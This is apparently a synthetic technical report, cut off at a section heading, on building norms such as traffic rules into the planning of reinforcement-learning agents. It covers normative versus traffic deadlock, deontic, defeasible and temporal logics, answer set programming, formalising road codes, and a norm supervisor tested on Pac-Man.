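# Building norms into the planning of autonomous agents, and avoiding deadlock

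## Norms, planners and two kinds of deadlock

A self-driving car follows the shortest route to its destination and, near the end, comes to a private road that it is not allowed to use. It can turn round and find another way, or it could have kept to public roads from the start. The car's behaviour depends on the stage of its decision-making at which it applies the rule about private roads.

A norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits something, and that an agent is able to break. Examples include traffic laws, a hospital's privacy rules and the custom of queuing. An autonomous agent is a machine or program that observes its surroundings and selects its own actions, such as a driverless car or a warehouse robot. Engineers can make such an agent follow norms in two broad ways. They can leave its decision-making as it is and add a supervisor, a separate module that blocks forbidden actions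 before the agent carries them out. Or they can build the norms into the planning, the part of the system that chooses actions by their later consequences. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, used a private-road example to show what the supervisor approach misses.

Neither approach determines what happens when several vehicles meet. Cars that each obey every rule can still block one another permanently. Researchers call this a deadlock, but they also use the word for a different problem that can affect a single car on an empty road.

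### States, actions and Q-values

Most research on norm-following agents describes the agent's world as a Markov decision process. A small example has all the parts. A car stands at a red light. Its destination lies straight across the junction, and a longer road to the right leads there as well. (There is no cross traffic, to keep the sums short.)

- The states are the situations the car can be in: at the junction with the light red, at the junction with the light green, on the side road, arrived.
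- The actions are what the car can do in each state. At the red light it can wait, drive straight on or turn right.
- The transition probabilities give, for each state and action, the chance of each next state. Suppose that after one time step of waiting the light is green with probability 1/4 and still red with probability 3/4.
- The rewards are numbers that the designer attaches to each step. Every time step costs 1, and arriving earns 20.

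"Markov" means the chances of each next state depend only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there. A policy maps each state to the action the agent takes, for instance "at red, wait; at green, drive on".

To choose well, the agent needs a measure of each action's long-run value. This measure, the Q-value, is the expected total of future rewards if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards.

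Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The first term, r₀, is the reward for action a, and the later terms are the rewards for the actions the policy chooses afterwards. E is the average over all possible chance outcomes. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the value of a state in the same way, except that the policy also chooses the first action. In every state, an optimal policy takes the action with the highest Q-value.

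For a trip this short, γ can stay at 1. Driving straight through the red light takes one step and is worth 20 − 1 = 19. Turning right takes four steps and is worth 16. After waiting one step, the best policy is to drive straight on whatever the light's colour, so waiting is worth 18. The optimal policy is to run the red light because the designer left traffic law out of the rewards.

In practice an agent usually learns its Q-values by trial and error. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, gives the standard rule, known as Q-learning. Each time action a takes the agent from state s to state s′ and brings reward r, the agent corrects its old estimate:

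Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

The term in brackets is the difference between what the step turned out to be worth, including the value of the best next action a′, and the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of this difference the agent adds to the old estimate. With α at 1/2 and every estimate starting at 0, the first run through the red light raises the Q-value of "straight on" to 9.5, the second raises it to 14.25, and further runs bring it towards 19. The agent needs a great many attempts, but no table of transition probabilities. The alternative is search, in which the agent uses a model of the world to work out, while it is running, where each sequence of actions would lead. Both methods count as planning, since in both the later consequences of an action decide whether the agent takes it.

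### What a norm is, and what it is not

In deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation, O(p | q) means that p is obligatory when q holds, F(p | q) that p is forbidden, and P(p | q) that p is permitted. In the textbook systems, one of the three is enough to define the others. For example, p is forbidden exactly when not-p is obligatory, and permitted exactly when not-p is not obligatory. Necessity and possibility are related in the same way, and their comparison with obligation and permission is many centuries old, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic*.

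Real rules can have exceptions. Neufeld's 2022 paper uses a pair of norms that fits the car at the junction: a driver may not proceed at a red light, but may turn right at a red light if it is safe. Logicians call the permission in the second norm a strong permission because it overrides an existing prohibition, rather than just meaning that there isn't one.

It can only override the prohibition if turning right is a case of proceeding. Human drivers take this for granted, but a program needs a counts-as rule, which has the general form "in context C, X counts as Y". Here, turning right counts as proceeding. Another counts-as rule could help define "safe", for example by making any movement within one metre of another object count as unsafe. Neufeld (2024) gives a hospital example in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*. One norm forbids violating patient privacy,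 and the record shows that somebody opened file X. This is a violation only under the counts-as rule "opening file X counts as violating patient privacy". A normative system therefore has three parts: the obligations, prohibitions and permissions, the counts-as rules that define their terms, and a way to resolve conflicts between them.

The norms also have to connect with the decision process. A traffic law refers to red lights, not camera pixels, so designers label each state with short statements that are true there, such as "light red" or "junction clear". Alcaraz notes that the agent can work out the labels on entering a state instead of storing them in advance. Either way, a norm is only as reliable as the labels it depends on. If the car's software mistakes a cyclist for a shadow, the label "junction clear" is wrong, and so is every legal conclusion based on it.

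An agent can break a norm, but not a physical constraint. Shea-Blymyer (2021), in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of a car that tries to stop at every stop sign but drives past one because its brakes have failed. If an engineer had written the norm as a necessity, so that the car stops in every possible course of events, then no possible course of events would contain a violation, and the formula could not describe what the car with failed brakes did. Neufeld and van Berkel (2026) make the same point in *Normative Narrator*, writing that norms express "ideality, not mere actuality".

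A wall across the far side of the junction would change the decision process, because no action would then lead through to the destination. A red light leaves "straight on" available with the same consequences as before, and the norm only marks it as a violation. Norms are also separate from what Shea-Blymyer calls the system's mission. The car's mission is to reach its destination, and the rewards of 20 and −1 express this.

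A supervisor that deletes forbidden actions therefore treats a red light as if it were a wall. This shortcut is reasonable as long as the agent still has a lawful action available.

### Where a norm can act

The most direct way to apply a norm is to filter actions between the policy and the wheels. Neufeld and van Berkel describe a supervisor that passes the agent only the actions that break the fewest norms. At the red light, such a supervisor removes "straight on" and leaves "wait", with a Q-value of 18, and "turn right", with 16. A filtered policy is trained without the norms and picks the action with the highest Q-value among those the supervisor leaves, so here it waits.

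But the figure of 18 is correct only if the car runs the light one step later. The supervisor will forbid that too, until the light turns green. This takes four steps on average, and crossing takes a fifth, so waiting is worth 15, one point less than turning right. The loss is trivial here, but it has a general cause. The Q-values of an agent trained without norms are calculated as if the agent will keep breaking them. As Neufeld wrote in 2024, an agent with an add-on supervisor "cannot incorporate the norms it is subject to into its planning". Engineers can reduce this problem with a shield, a supervisor computed in advance from a model of the environment, which also blocks actions that lead to later violations.

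A designer can make the agent itself take the norms into account by putting them into the training objective. The agent is then punished for each violation while it learns, so its Q-values come to reflect lawful futures. If compliance takes priority over speed, turning right at the red light is still worth 16, while waiting one step and then taking the best lawful action is worth −1 + ¼ × 19 + ¾ × 16 = 15.75, so the trained car turns right. Designs differ in how they combine the norms with the mission. One design, Ordered Normative Restraining Bolts, makes each norm a separate objective (AIhub, 2025).

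Training an agent to follow norms fixes those norms in its policy. Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a car that obeys all traffic rules but overtakes cyclists at an unsettling speed, so someone adds a norm against it. Conventional methods would require retraining the car, which is slow and expensive when it is already on the road. They propose a search at run time instead. The agent looks a fixed number of steps ahead, finds the course of action with the smallest total penalty for violations, and among equally good courses prefers the one closest to what the trained policy would have done. It can therefore take account of a new norm at once and still plan beyond its next action. However, the search needs a usable model of the surroundings and has to finish before the car must move. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus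 (2025) remark that researchers have explored planning under norms comparatively little.

All of these methods take the norms as given and are ways to make one agent obey them. The fourth place for a norm is outside the agent, in the design of the rules that everyone on the road shares. *LiveNet* (2024), a paper on robots that meet in tight spaces, lists several conventions that engineers have tried: the rightmost robot moves first, the first to arrive goes first, or the robots bid for priority in an auction. If the rulebook lacks such a convention, no supervisor or training method can supply it. A convention also works only among agents that follow it, and *LiveNet* warns that these schemes often falter when some agents behave unpredictably.

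A designer can build in norms at more than one place. Neufeld and van Berkel point out that punishments during training, followed by a filter during operation, can perform much better than a filter alone.

### Normative deadlock, traffic deadlock and livelock

Suppose an ambulance with its siren on pulls up behind the car at the red light, and the law requires drivers to clear the way at once. A cyclist is passing on the right, so a right turn would be unsafe and is no longer permitted. Driving straight on or turning right would break the red-light rule, and waiting would break the duty to make way. This is a normative deadlock, which Neufeld's 2024 paper formally defines as a state in which every available action violates at least one norm. In the same paper, the car in the private-road example reaches a deadlock when the road leading to the private road is one-way, because it can only trespass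 or reverse illegally.

Whether a state is a normative deadlock depends on the whole normative system, including its exceptions. If a rule lets drivers cross the stop line to make room for an ambulance, the car at the junction has a lawful way out. Some normative deadlocks are therefore caused by faults in the rulebook, while others, like the one in the one-way street, are caused by the plan that took the car there. If neither the rules nor the plan prevents a deadlock, the agent needs a way to choose the least bad action. Some legal codes help by including contrary-to-duty obligations, which set out what to do once another norm is broken.

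In another version of the example, there is no ambulance or cyclist, the traffic lights are off, and a second driverless car arrives from the opposite direction, due to turn left across the first car's path. *STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the first car can stop to let the second turn while the second stops to let the first through. Each car has a lawful action, which is to wait, and takes it. This is a traffic deadlock, in which several agents each wait for another and none can ever move. Cheng and colleagues represent it as a graph with an arrow from each vehicle to the one it is waiting for. A closed loop of arrows indicates a traffic deadlock.

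The idea came to traffic from computing, where programs compete for memory or a printer. Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, takes four conditions that computer scientists set out in 1971 and applies them to warehouse vehicles, for which the resource is a stretch of road or floor. The conditions are: only one party can use a resource at a time; each party keeps what it has while it waits for more; nobody can take a resource away from another party; and the parties wait for one another in a circle. These conditions don't involve norms, and the definition of a normative deadlock doesn't require a second vehicle.

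Anyone evaluating such a system can find every normative deadlock in a log of violations, because the agent breaks some rule whatever it does, but the log may show no violations during a traffic deadlock. Checking actions one at a time also gives no warning of a traffic deadlock. Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard (2026) observe in *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* that actions that are safe when chosen can still lead a group of robots into one.

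The two kinds of deadlock can also occur together. Suppose both cars have already rolled past the line when they stop, and the law forbids both standing in a junction and driving into another vehicle's path. Each car then breaks a norm whether it waits or moves, so each is in a normative deadlock, and the pair is in a traffic deadlock.

In a livelock, agents keep moving but never reach their goals. Müller gives the example of two storage machines heading for the same shelf. Each backs away to let the other pass, returns, meets the other again and backs away again. *Avoiding Deadlocks Is Not Enough* (2024) describes two simulated airplanes that circle a shared target without ever arriving. A test that looks for stationary vehicles will miss livelocks. Cheng and colleagues, for instance, draw an arrow only from a vehicle that has stopped, so their graph would contain no arrows if two cars kept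 edging forward and backing off.

Authors use the word "deadlock" differently. Cheng and colleagues use it for the circle of waiting cars. Sinhmar and colleagues use it for mutual yielding and also for a single robot that freezes because it finds every forward motion unsafe. A car frozen in that way is in neither kind of deadlock if it may lawfully stand where it is and nobody is waiting for it in return, so "standstill" is the better word. From here on, this report always qualifies "deadlock". "Normative deadlock" means that no lawful action exists, and "traffic deadlock" means that several agents each wait for another and none can ever move.

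## Writing the norms in a logic that handles exceptions and violations

Whether engineers filter an agent's actions, train it on the norms or let it search ahead, some program has to work out what the norms require in the present situation and which of the available actions would break them. Before a program can apply a statute this way, somebody has to rewrite it in a formal language, and some formal languages can't express certain rules.

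### Where ordinary logic fails

Suppose a programmer writes three rules in classical logic, the if–then logic of mathematics: "if the light is red, proceeding is not allowed", "if the light is red and it is safe, turning right is allowed" and "turning right is proceeding". When the light is red and it is safe, these rules imply that turning right is both allowed and not allowed. In classical logic a contradiction implies every other statement, so any further conclusions the program draws are useless.

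In classical logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, so an exception added as a new premise cannot override an existing rule. The programmer has to rewrite the rule itself ("if the light is red and the car is not making a safe right turn, proceeding is not allowed") and do so again for each new exception. Rule 141 of the Queensland road rules, which forbids overtaking a vehicle on its left, has seven exceptions.

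Standard deontic logic, the best-known logic of obligation, adds an operator O to classical logic. Op is true if p holds in every ideal alternative to the present situation. Two of its axioms matter here (¬ means "not", ∧ means "and"):

K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)

D: ¬(Op ∧ O¬p)

Axiom K lets obligations combine. If a driver ought to stop, and it ought to be that stopping drivers signal, then the driver ought to signal. Axiom D prevents the same thing from being both obligatory and forbidden. It assumes that at least one ideal alternative always exists, in other words that obligations never conflict. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) discusses a mother who has promised to meet a friend for dinner when her child suddenly needs to go to hospital. Standard deontic logic can't represent that she has two duties and must break one, because two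 contradictory obligations would make everything obligatory. The same problem arises for the driver with a red light ahead and an ambulance behind.

Duties that arise from a breach are harder still. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the classic puzzle in 1963:

1. A certain man ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
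4. He does not go.

In English these sentences are consistent, none follows from the others, and together they imply that the man ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming. Write g for "he goes" and t for "he tells them". The literal translation is Og, O(g → t), ¬g → O¬t and ¬g. Axiom K gives Ot from Og and O(g → t), and ordinary logic gives O¬t from ¬g → O¬t and ¬g. Together, Ot and O¬t contradict axiom D, so the translation is inconsistent.

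Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, consider the obvious ways to remove the contradiction, each of which makes one of the man's duties redundant. If we write sentence 3 as O(¬g → ¬t), it already follows from Og. If we write sentence 2 as g → Ot, it follows from ¬g, because a conditional with a false "if" part is always true.

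Sentence 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only if the man breaks his duty to go. Another example pairs the norm that you ought not to kill with the norm that if you kill, you ought to kill gently. In standard deontic logic, if an act is obligatory, so is everything it implies. Killing gently implies killing, so a murderer who ought to kill gently also ought to kill, which contradicts the duty not to. Traffic law has many contrary-to-duty obligations. For example, a driver must not cause a collision, but a driver who has caused one must stop at the scene.

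Logicians responded in the 1960s by ranking situations from best to worst instead of sorting them into ideal and not ideal. In Chisholm's case, the best situation is that the man goes and tells them he is coming, followed by going without telling them, then staying at home and saying nothing, and finally announcing a visit and not going. The conditional obligation O(q | p) is true if q holds in the best situations where p holds. All of Chisholm's norms are then true together. However, as Pigozzi and van der Torre explain, this logic doesn't allow us to infer "he ought not to tell them" from "if he does not go, he ought not to tell them" and "he does not go". A machine needs that conclusion to determine what it must do now.

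### Defeasible deontic logic

Defeasible deontic logic does allow that step, and it lets exceptions remove conclusions. Its rules come in three strengths:

- A strict rule, written with →, holds without exception. Sparrows are birds.
- A defeasible rule, written with ⇒, holds unless something speaks against it. Birds fly.
- A defeater, written with ⇝, can block a conclusion but never support one. "It may be a penguin" is a reason to stop assuming that a bird flies.

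Each rule also has one of two modes, counts-as for rules that lead to facts and obligation for rules that lead to obligations. Prohibitions become obligation rules with a negative conclusion, and strong permissions become defeaters. A superiority relation lists which rule overrides the other when two conflict.

The norms for the junction, with the counts-as rules they need, look like this:

| Name | Mode and strength | Rule |
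|---|---|---|
| Red light | obligation, defeasible | red ⇒ ¬proceed |
| Right-turn permission | obligation, defeater | red, turn right, safe ⇝ proceed |
| Turning | counts-as, strict | turn right → proceed |
| Crossing | counts-as, strict | drive straight on → proceed |
| One metre | counts-as, strict | turn right, object within 1 m → ¬safe |
| Safe by default | counts-as, defeasible | (no condition) ⇒ safe |
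| Still by default | counts-as, defeasible | (no condition) ⇒ ¬proceed |

Neufeld's 2024 paper gives the conditions under which a conclusion is provable. It is definitely provable if it is a fact or follows from facts by strict rules alone. Otherwise an obligation to do p is provable if three things hold:

1. Some strict or defeasible obligation rule has p as its conclusion, and all the rule's conditions are provable.
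2. The opposite obligation, to do ¬p, is not definitely provable.
3. Every obligation rule on the opposite side, including defeaters, fails in one of two ways. Either one of its conditions is not provable, or a stronger applicable rule supports p.

"Not provable" means an exhaustive search for a proof has failed. The same conditions determine which facts hold, except that counts-as rules replace obligation rules.

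To judge an action, the program adds it to the facts and derives what follows. Suppose the car turns right at the red light and nothing is within a metre of it. The turning rule makes "proceed" a definite fact. The car also counts as safe, because the default supports this and the only rule against it, the one-metre rule, has an unmet condition. The red-light rule supports a duty not to proceed, and its condition, the red light, is a fact. But all the conditions of the right-turn permission are provable as well, and no stronger rule for "¬proceed" overcomes it. The third condition therefore fails, and the car has no provable duty to stay where it is. It has no duty to turn either, because the permission is a defeater and defeaters don't support conclusions.

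If a cyclist is half a metre from the car's path, the one-metre rule makes "¬safe" a definite fact, so the default "safe" fails on the second condition. The right-turn permission requires "safe", so it no longer applies. Nothing else opposes the red-light rule, so the duty not to proceed is provable, and the car violates it by turning.

| Action at the red light | Is "¬proceed" obligatory? | Is "¬proceed" a fact? | Verdict |
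|---|---|---|---|
| Turn right, nothing within 1 m | no | no | lawful |
| Turn right, cyclist within 1 m | yes | no | violation |
| Drive straight on | yes | no | violation |
| Wait | yes | yes | lawful |

Small decisions in the encoding matter. The permission has to mention "proceed", because a defeater for "turn right" would not block the ban on proceeding. Without the rule "still by default", the program would find a waiting car in violation of the law, because it could not prove that standing still fulfils the duty not to proceed.

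The default "safe" is also risky because sensors can miss objects. In Neufeld's construction, the program adds a negative fact for every label missing from the current state. If the sensors miss the cyclist, the program adds "no object within 1 m" as a fact, and the turn becomes lawful. A more cautious drafter could drop the default and make the permission depend on a label such as "clearance confirmed", so that the car would wait if a reading were missing.

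If two applicable rules conflict and neither is stronger, the logic yields neither conclusion. For example, a drafter might write the duty to make way for an ambulance as "siren ⇒ proceed" and forget to rank it against the red-light rule. Neither proceeding nor staying is then provably obligatory, so the output doesn't show the driver's normative deadlock and every action appears lawful. If the drafter instead writes "siren ⇒ make way", and adds that turning right or driving on counts as making way, both duties remain provable. With a cyclist on the right, every action breaks one of them, and the output correctly shows the deadlock. Anyone reviewing such a rulebook should therefore search for pairs of unranked rules that can apply together, because a missing priority can make the driver seem free to choose any action.

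According to both of Neufeld's papers, the time needed to derive all conclusions from a theory, which consists of facts and rules, grows only in proportion to the theory's size. An open-source theorem prover called SPINdle derives the conclusions.

### What counts as a violation

The last column of the table follows a definition from Neufeld's 2024 paper. An action violates the normative system if, with the action among the facts, the program can prove that some statement is obligatory but cannot prove that it is true. This includes cases where the program can prove that the agent did the opposite of its duty, and cases where it finds no proof that the agent did its duty.

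Earlier versions of Neufeld's supervisor used a simpler test, which ruled out an action only if the prover could show that the action itself was forbidden. This test works for "do not turn right" but not for duties that an agent can fulfil in several ways. In Neufeld's example, a merchant in a computer game crosses a forest to reach a market. If bandits attack, the norms oblige the merchant to negotiate. Handing over the goods counts as negotiating. Suppose singing does too. To use the simpler test, the programmer has to turn "negotiate" into duties about concrete actions. But the merchant can do only one thing at a time, so a duty to hand over the goods forbids singing, and vice versa. The encoding creates a conflict that is not in the norms. Under the newer definition, the program adds "sing" to the facts, derives "negotiate", and finds the duty fulfilled. If it adds "fight", it cannot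 derive "negotiate" and reports a violation. A driver's duty to make way is similar, since pulling over to either side may fulfil it.

The definition also gives sensible answers to the puzzles. The two norms about killing can be written as "(no condition) ⇒ ¬kill" and "kill ⇒ gentle". A brutal killer violates both and a gentle one violates only the ban on killing, so a later stage can use the difference, for instance by counting violations during learning. No duty to kill follows, because obligations in this logic don't spread along counts-as rules. In Chisholm's case, with the rules "(no condition) ⇒ g", "g ⇒ t" and "¬g ⇒ ¬t", the man who stays at home has violated his duty to go and now has a duty not to say he is coming. The rule "g ⇒ t" doesn't apply, because g is not provable.

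### Temporal logic

The derivations above judge one action in one situation. Many traffic rules are about order and duration instead, such as signalling before a turn or waiting until a light changes. Linear temporal logic is made for such rules. Its formulas are true or false of a whole course of events, and its main operators are X (in the next state), F (eventually), G (always) and U (until). The formula

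G(red → (¬proceed U green))

means that whenever the light is red, the car doesn't proceed until it is green. Engineers already have methods for computing policies and shields from formulas like this, which makes the language attractive.

Researchers have disputed whether temporal logic can represent norms at all. Guido Governatori and Mustafa Hashmi argued in 2015 that it suits legal norms poorly, and Governatori conjectured that no formula of temporal logic behaves like an obligation. Natasha Alechina and colleagues replied that formulas can at least describe the courses of events in which nobody breaks a norm. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that both sides' claims were correct.

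They proved the conjecture in a few lines. Suppose some formula stood for "p is obligatory when q" and was true of exactly those courses of events that comply with the obligation. Its negation would then stand for "p is not obligatory when q", which is a permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so every course of events complies with it, and the negation would be true of all of them. The formula and its negation would then both be true of any course of events that complies with the obligation, which is impossible.

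A formula can still describe compliance. For "p is obligatory when q", this is G(q → p). The red-light norms become

G((red ∧ ¬(turn right ∧ safe)) → ¬proceed)

This is the classical rewriting again, with the exception written into the condition. The permission has no formula of its own, and a drafter who adds an exception must find and change every formula it affects. Neufeld and colleagues automated this with an algorithm that goes through every combination of labels, uses a prover for defeasible deontic logic to check whether a state with those labels violates the norms, and writes a formula that keeps the agent out of states that do. The work doubles with each additional label, so 20 labels give about a million combinations, but the algorithm has to run only once, before training.

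Tests of this on the merchant game found two weaknesses. The temporal logic used here describes states, so the algorithm has to translate an action into the change it causes. It translated felling a tree as "the merchant is at a tree, and in the next state is at a pile of wood". That also describes a merchant walking from a tree to a neighbouring pile of wood, so the formula would wrongly forbid this step.

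Contrary-to-duty norms were the other weakness. In one version of the game, the merchant had to keep out of dangerous areas and, if it was in one, to negotiate. The only way out of its home region led through danger. A formula demanding full compliance required the merchant never to be in danger, so the merchant never left home. Weak compliance accepts a breach if the agent fulfils the duty that the breach triggers. Under weak compliance, the ban on dangerous areas had no effect, and the best route went through a second dangerous area that the merchant could have avoided. A supervisor using defeasible deontic logic produced the intended behaviour. The merchant crossed the unavoidable area, negotiated there and stayed out of the other one.

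A single temporal formula that a course of events either satisfies or fails is therefore a poor tool for an agent that may have to break a norm. This objection does not apply to rules that the agent can always keep.

### Answer set programming with obligations

In answer set programming, a solver takes logical rules and finds the sets of conclusions that satisfy them, called answer sets. It handles exceptions with the negation "not p", which means that there is no evidence for p, whereas "¬p" means that p is provably false. Take the rule "the lamp is lit if the power is on and the bulb is not broken". If the power is on, the solver concludes that the lamp is lit, but it drops that conclusion once someone adds that the bulb is broken.

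Hatschka and colleagues express norms as weak constraints, which a solution may violate. Each constraint has a weight and a level, and the solver minimises the total weight of the violated constraints at the highest level first, then at the next. In the mother's dilemma, they put taking the child to hospital at level 3 and the dinner at level 2. The solver finds a single best solution, in which she takes the child. They give similar patterns for conditional duties, exceptions and contrary-to-duty norms.

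Their encoding, however, keeps axiom D and requires the agent to carry out every obligation in the solution, so the promise to the friend is absent from the winning answer set. Only the penalty shows that the mother gave something up. Pigozzi and van der Torre call the general difficulty the drowning problem. A technique that resolves conflicts by withdrawing obligations may also withdraw the violated ones, which leaves no record of the violation for an agent that has to apologise, compensate or explain itself.

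Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre, in *Deontic Equilibrium Logic with eXplicit negation*, weaken axiom D instead. They allow something to be both obligatory and forbidden, provided the facts already settle whether it is the case. Their example is a set of rules for holiday cottages: there must be no fence; if there is one, it must be white; and a cottage by the sea must have a fence. They deliberately leave the seaside rule unranked. If the owner of a seaside cottage has not yet decided whether to build a fence, the program has no answer set, which signals a dilemma. Once the owner builds one, the program has an answer set containing the broken ban, the fulfilled seaside duty and a new duty to paint the fence white.

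When an agent about to act faces a dilemma, a solver given only the present situation may return nothing. A supervisor therefore has to add the outcome of each candidate action, including what the action makes false, to the facts before it calls the solver.

In *deolingo*, Cabalar and Moar describe a program of the same name that puts this logic into practice. It translates obligations and prohibitions into ordinary answer set rules and passes them to an established solver, clingo. Its input language distinguishes a violated obligation, where failure is provable, from a non-fulfilled one, where a proof of success is merely missing. If the programmer annotates the rules in plain English, deolingo can also print why an obligation holds. Neufeld and van Berkel used it to build a simulated taxi, and one of the printed explanations is that there is a hurricane and that a hurricane counts as an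 emergency.

The taxi example also shows that norms are awkward to write in a language that cannot express time. Neufeld and van Berkel's norms require a taxi with a passenger to be at the destination and, as long as it isn't there, to move towards it. The duty to move is formally a contrary-to-duty obligation, so a taxi on an ordinary trip is in breach until it arrives. With the supervisor switched on, the taxi never broke the duty to head for the destination, but it broke the duty to be there 6.24 times per episode on average. Anyone auditing the log would have to know which of these two counts to ignore. Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, have since combined this deontic logic with a temporal form of answer set programming, so that one program can include both deadlines and duties.

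This flexibility requires more computing time. Cabalar and colleagues show that deciding whether a program has any answer set is NP-complete even if no rule has alternatives in its conclusion, and harder if some do. No known method solves every NP-complete problem quickly, whereas defeasible deontic logic needs only linear time. Solvers are often fast in practice, but a car needs its answer before a deadline, so the engineers would have to measure the longest solving times on their own rulebook.

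### What happened with real traffic codes

Textbook puzzles have two to four norms. Two papers in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, eds., 2022) describe attempts to formalize actual law.

Lukas Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center worked with a carmaker, a law firm and a software company on the German road traffic regulations. They found more than 160 rules relevant to motorway driving and formalized 111 of them. Most of the others define terms. They used a formal vocabulary to describe objects and relations, such as "vehicle" and "in front of", and a small part of a temporal logic called duration calculus to describe timing. The rules needed over 600 terms. Fewer than 60 of these could not be fully formalized, about half of them because the law is vague. But those terms occur in so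 many rules that only 62% of the formalized rules were complete.

Rules that apply only "generally" are hard to formalise. German drivers, for example, must generally keep enough distance to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if it brakes suddenly. The law does not list every exception, though convoys and cars moving off in a queue are clear cases. Westhofen and colleagues therefore wrote each such rule twice. One version reports compliance only when it is certain, and the other reports a violation only when it is certain. The second version reports a violation of the distance rule only if the car is outside a convoy and moving faster than 10 metres per second. A car that follows too closely at walking pace gets neither verdict. This reflects the law's uncertainty better than a single threshold would, but it leaves a supervisor without a verdict in some cases, and somebody still has to decide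 what the car does then.

Hanif Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues encoded Queensland's overtaking rules in defeasible deontic logic. Rule 141 becomes one prohibition and seven permissions, each ranked above it. This follows the layout of the statute, so a lawyer can compare the two line by line. Such a comparison can reveal errors. The statute lets a driver pass a stationary vehicle on the left wherever this is safe, but the published encoding of that exception requires that the driver can pass safely "in a marked lane", a condition the statute attaches to multi-lane roads. On a road without marked lanes, a car that followed the encoding could not pass on the left, although the law allows it.

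Bhuiyan and colleagues evaluated their program by comparing its judgements of 40 overtaking manoeuvres with those of ordinary drivers and experts. People agreed with the program 84% of the time on manoeuvres designed to be clearly legal or illegal, but only 59% of the time on borderline ones, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The researchers take the lower figure as a sign that the borderline cases really were borderline. It also shows that the logic did not settle the vague terms. "The driver can safely overtake" enters the rules as a single statement, true or false, and other software must choose the distances and speeds at which it becomes true. Agreement with drivers is also not the same as agreement with the law, since, as the researchers point out, only the courts can interpret the law authoritatively in Australia.

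Vagueness affected both projects, although they used different logics. Westhofen and colleagues think the deeper problem is ensuring that lawyers, engineers and software all use each word with the same meaning. An engineer may train a camera system on pictures of wheeled road vehicles, while the lawyer who defined "vehicle" meant to include rail vehicles, and no proof rule would detect the mismatch.

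### Choosing a language

A sensible start is to mark every exception, defined term, deadline and duty that follows a breach in the rulebook. If nearly all the rules are limits that the agent can always respect, and the difficulty lies in timing, temporal logic is the natural choice because tools already exist for turning its formulas into shields. If the agent may be forced to break a rule, the designer needs a language that can express which norms the agent broke and what it must do next. Defeasible deontic logic does both within a predictable time, which suits a check that has to run in a moving vehicle. Answer set programming is better when the designer also wants to assign penalties to violations or to plan in the same program, and can accept a slower or less predictable solver.

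A system can also combine these languages. The algorithm of Neufeld and colleagues interprets the norms in defeasible deontic logic and passes the result to the agent in temporal logic. Cabalar and Moar mention an implementation of defeasible deontic logic that runs on an answer set solver, so a team can start with the simpler language and keep its rules if it later needs the solver.

Before encoding a whole statute, a team should test the candidate language on a few small cases: the four actions at the red light, Chisholm's man, the seaside fence, and the ambulance with no ranking between the two duties. Each has a known right answer and exposes a different fault. The team should also settle on a naming scheme early. Bhuiyan and colleagues cite a study in which several people encoded the same legal text and produced very different formulas, but agreed much more when they shared names and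 a method. For every vague term, the team should record in the rulebook who chose the threshold and what the agent does when it is unclear whether the term applies.

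## Filtering a trained agent's actions through a norm supervisor

Once a program can work out what the norms require, the least invasive way to use it is to leave the agent's training alone and have the program check the agent's actions as it runs. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues built such a checker around a prover for defeasible deontic logic. They tested it on Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player moves through a maze, eating food pellets and dodging ghosts. Eating a "power pellet" makes the ghosts "scared" for a while, and Pac-Man can then eat them for extra points. The tests imposed a "vegan" norm that forbids Pac-Man from eating ghosts. Obeying this norm means giving up those extra points, and sometimes Pac-Man cannot obey it.

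### One decision, step by step

The supervisor sits between the software that gives the agent its location and the policy that picks an action. Suppose Pac-Man is at a crossing in cell (2, 3), with a scared ghost two cells north in (2, 5). Pac-Man can go north, south, east or west, or stop.

1. The supervisor translates the situation into facts: Pac-Man is at (2, 3), the ghost is at (2, 5), and the ghost is scared.
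2. It adds the norm base, which contains the ban on eating ghosts and the rules that connect "eating" with Pac-Man's five actions. One rule makes this ghost count as within reach to the north, because both characters could enter (2, 4) next. Another extends the ban on eating to any move towards a scared ghost within reach. The supervisor generates only the location rules that apply at the moment, since the prover slows down as rules accumulate.
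3. The prover derives all the conclusions, among them that going north is forbidden.
4. The supervisor deletes "north" and passes the other four actions to the policy.
5. The policy takes the one with the highest Q-value.

Neufeld and colleagues interpreted the norm cautiously, counting any move that could reasonably end in eating a ghost as eating one. The supervisor therefore also blocks some moves that would have done no harm because the ghost would have gone in another direction.

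Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, writes the procedure as a small change to an ordinary policy. Without a supervisor, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value among all the actions A(s) available in state s. Under a normative system N, it takes

π_N(s) ∈ argmax Q(s, a), for a in A_N(s)

where A_N(s) is the set of lawful actions if there are any, and otherwise the set of least offending ones. The norms shorten the list of candidates and leave every Q-value as it was.

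### When no lawful action is left

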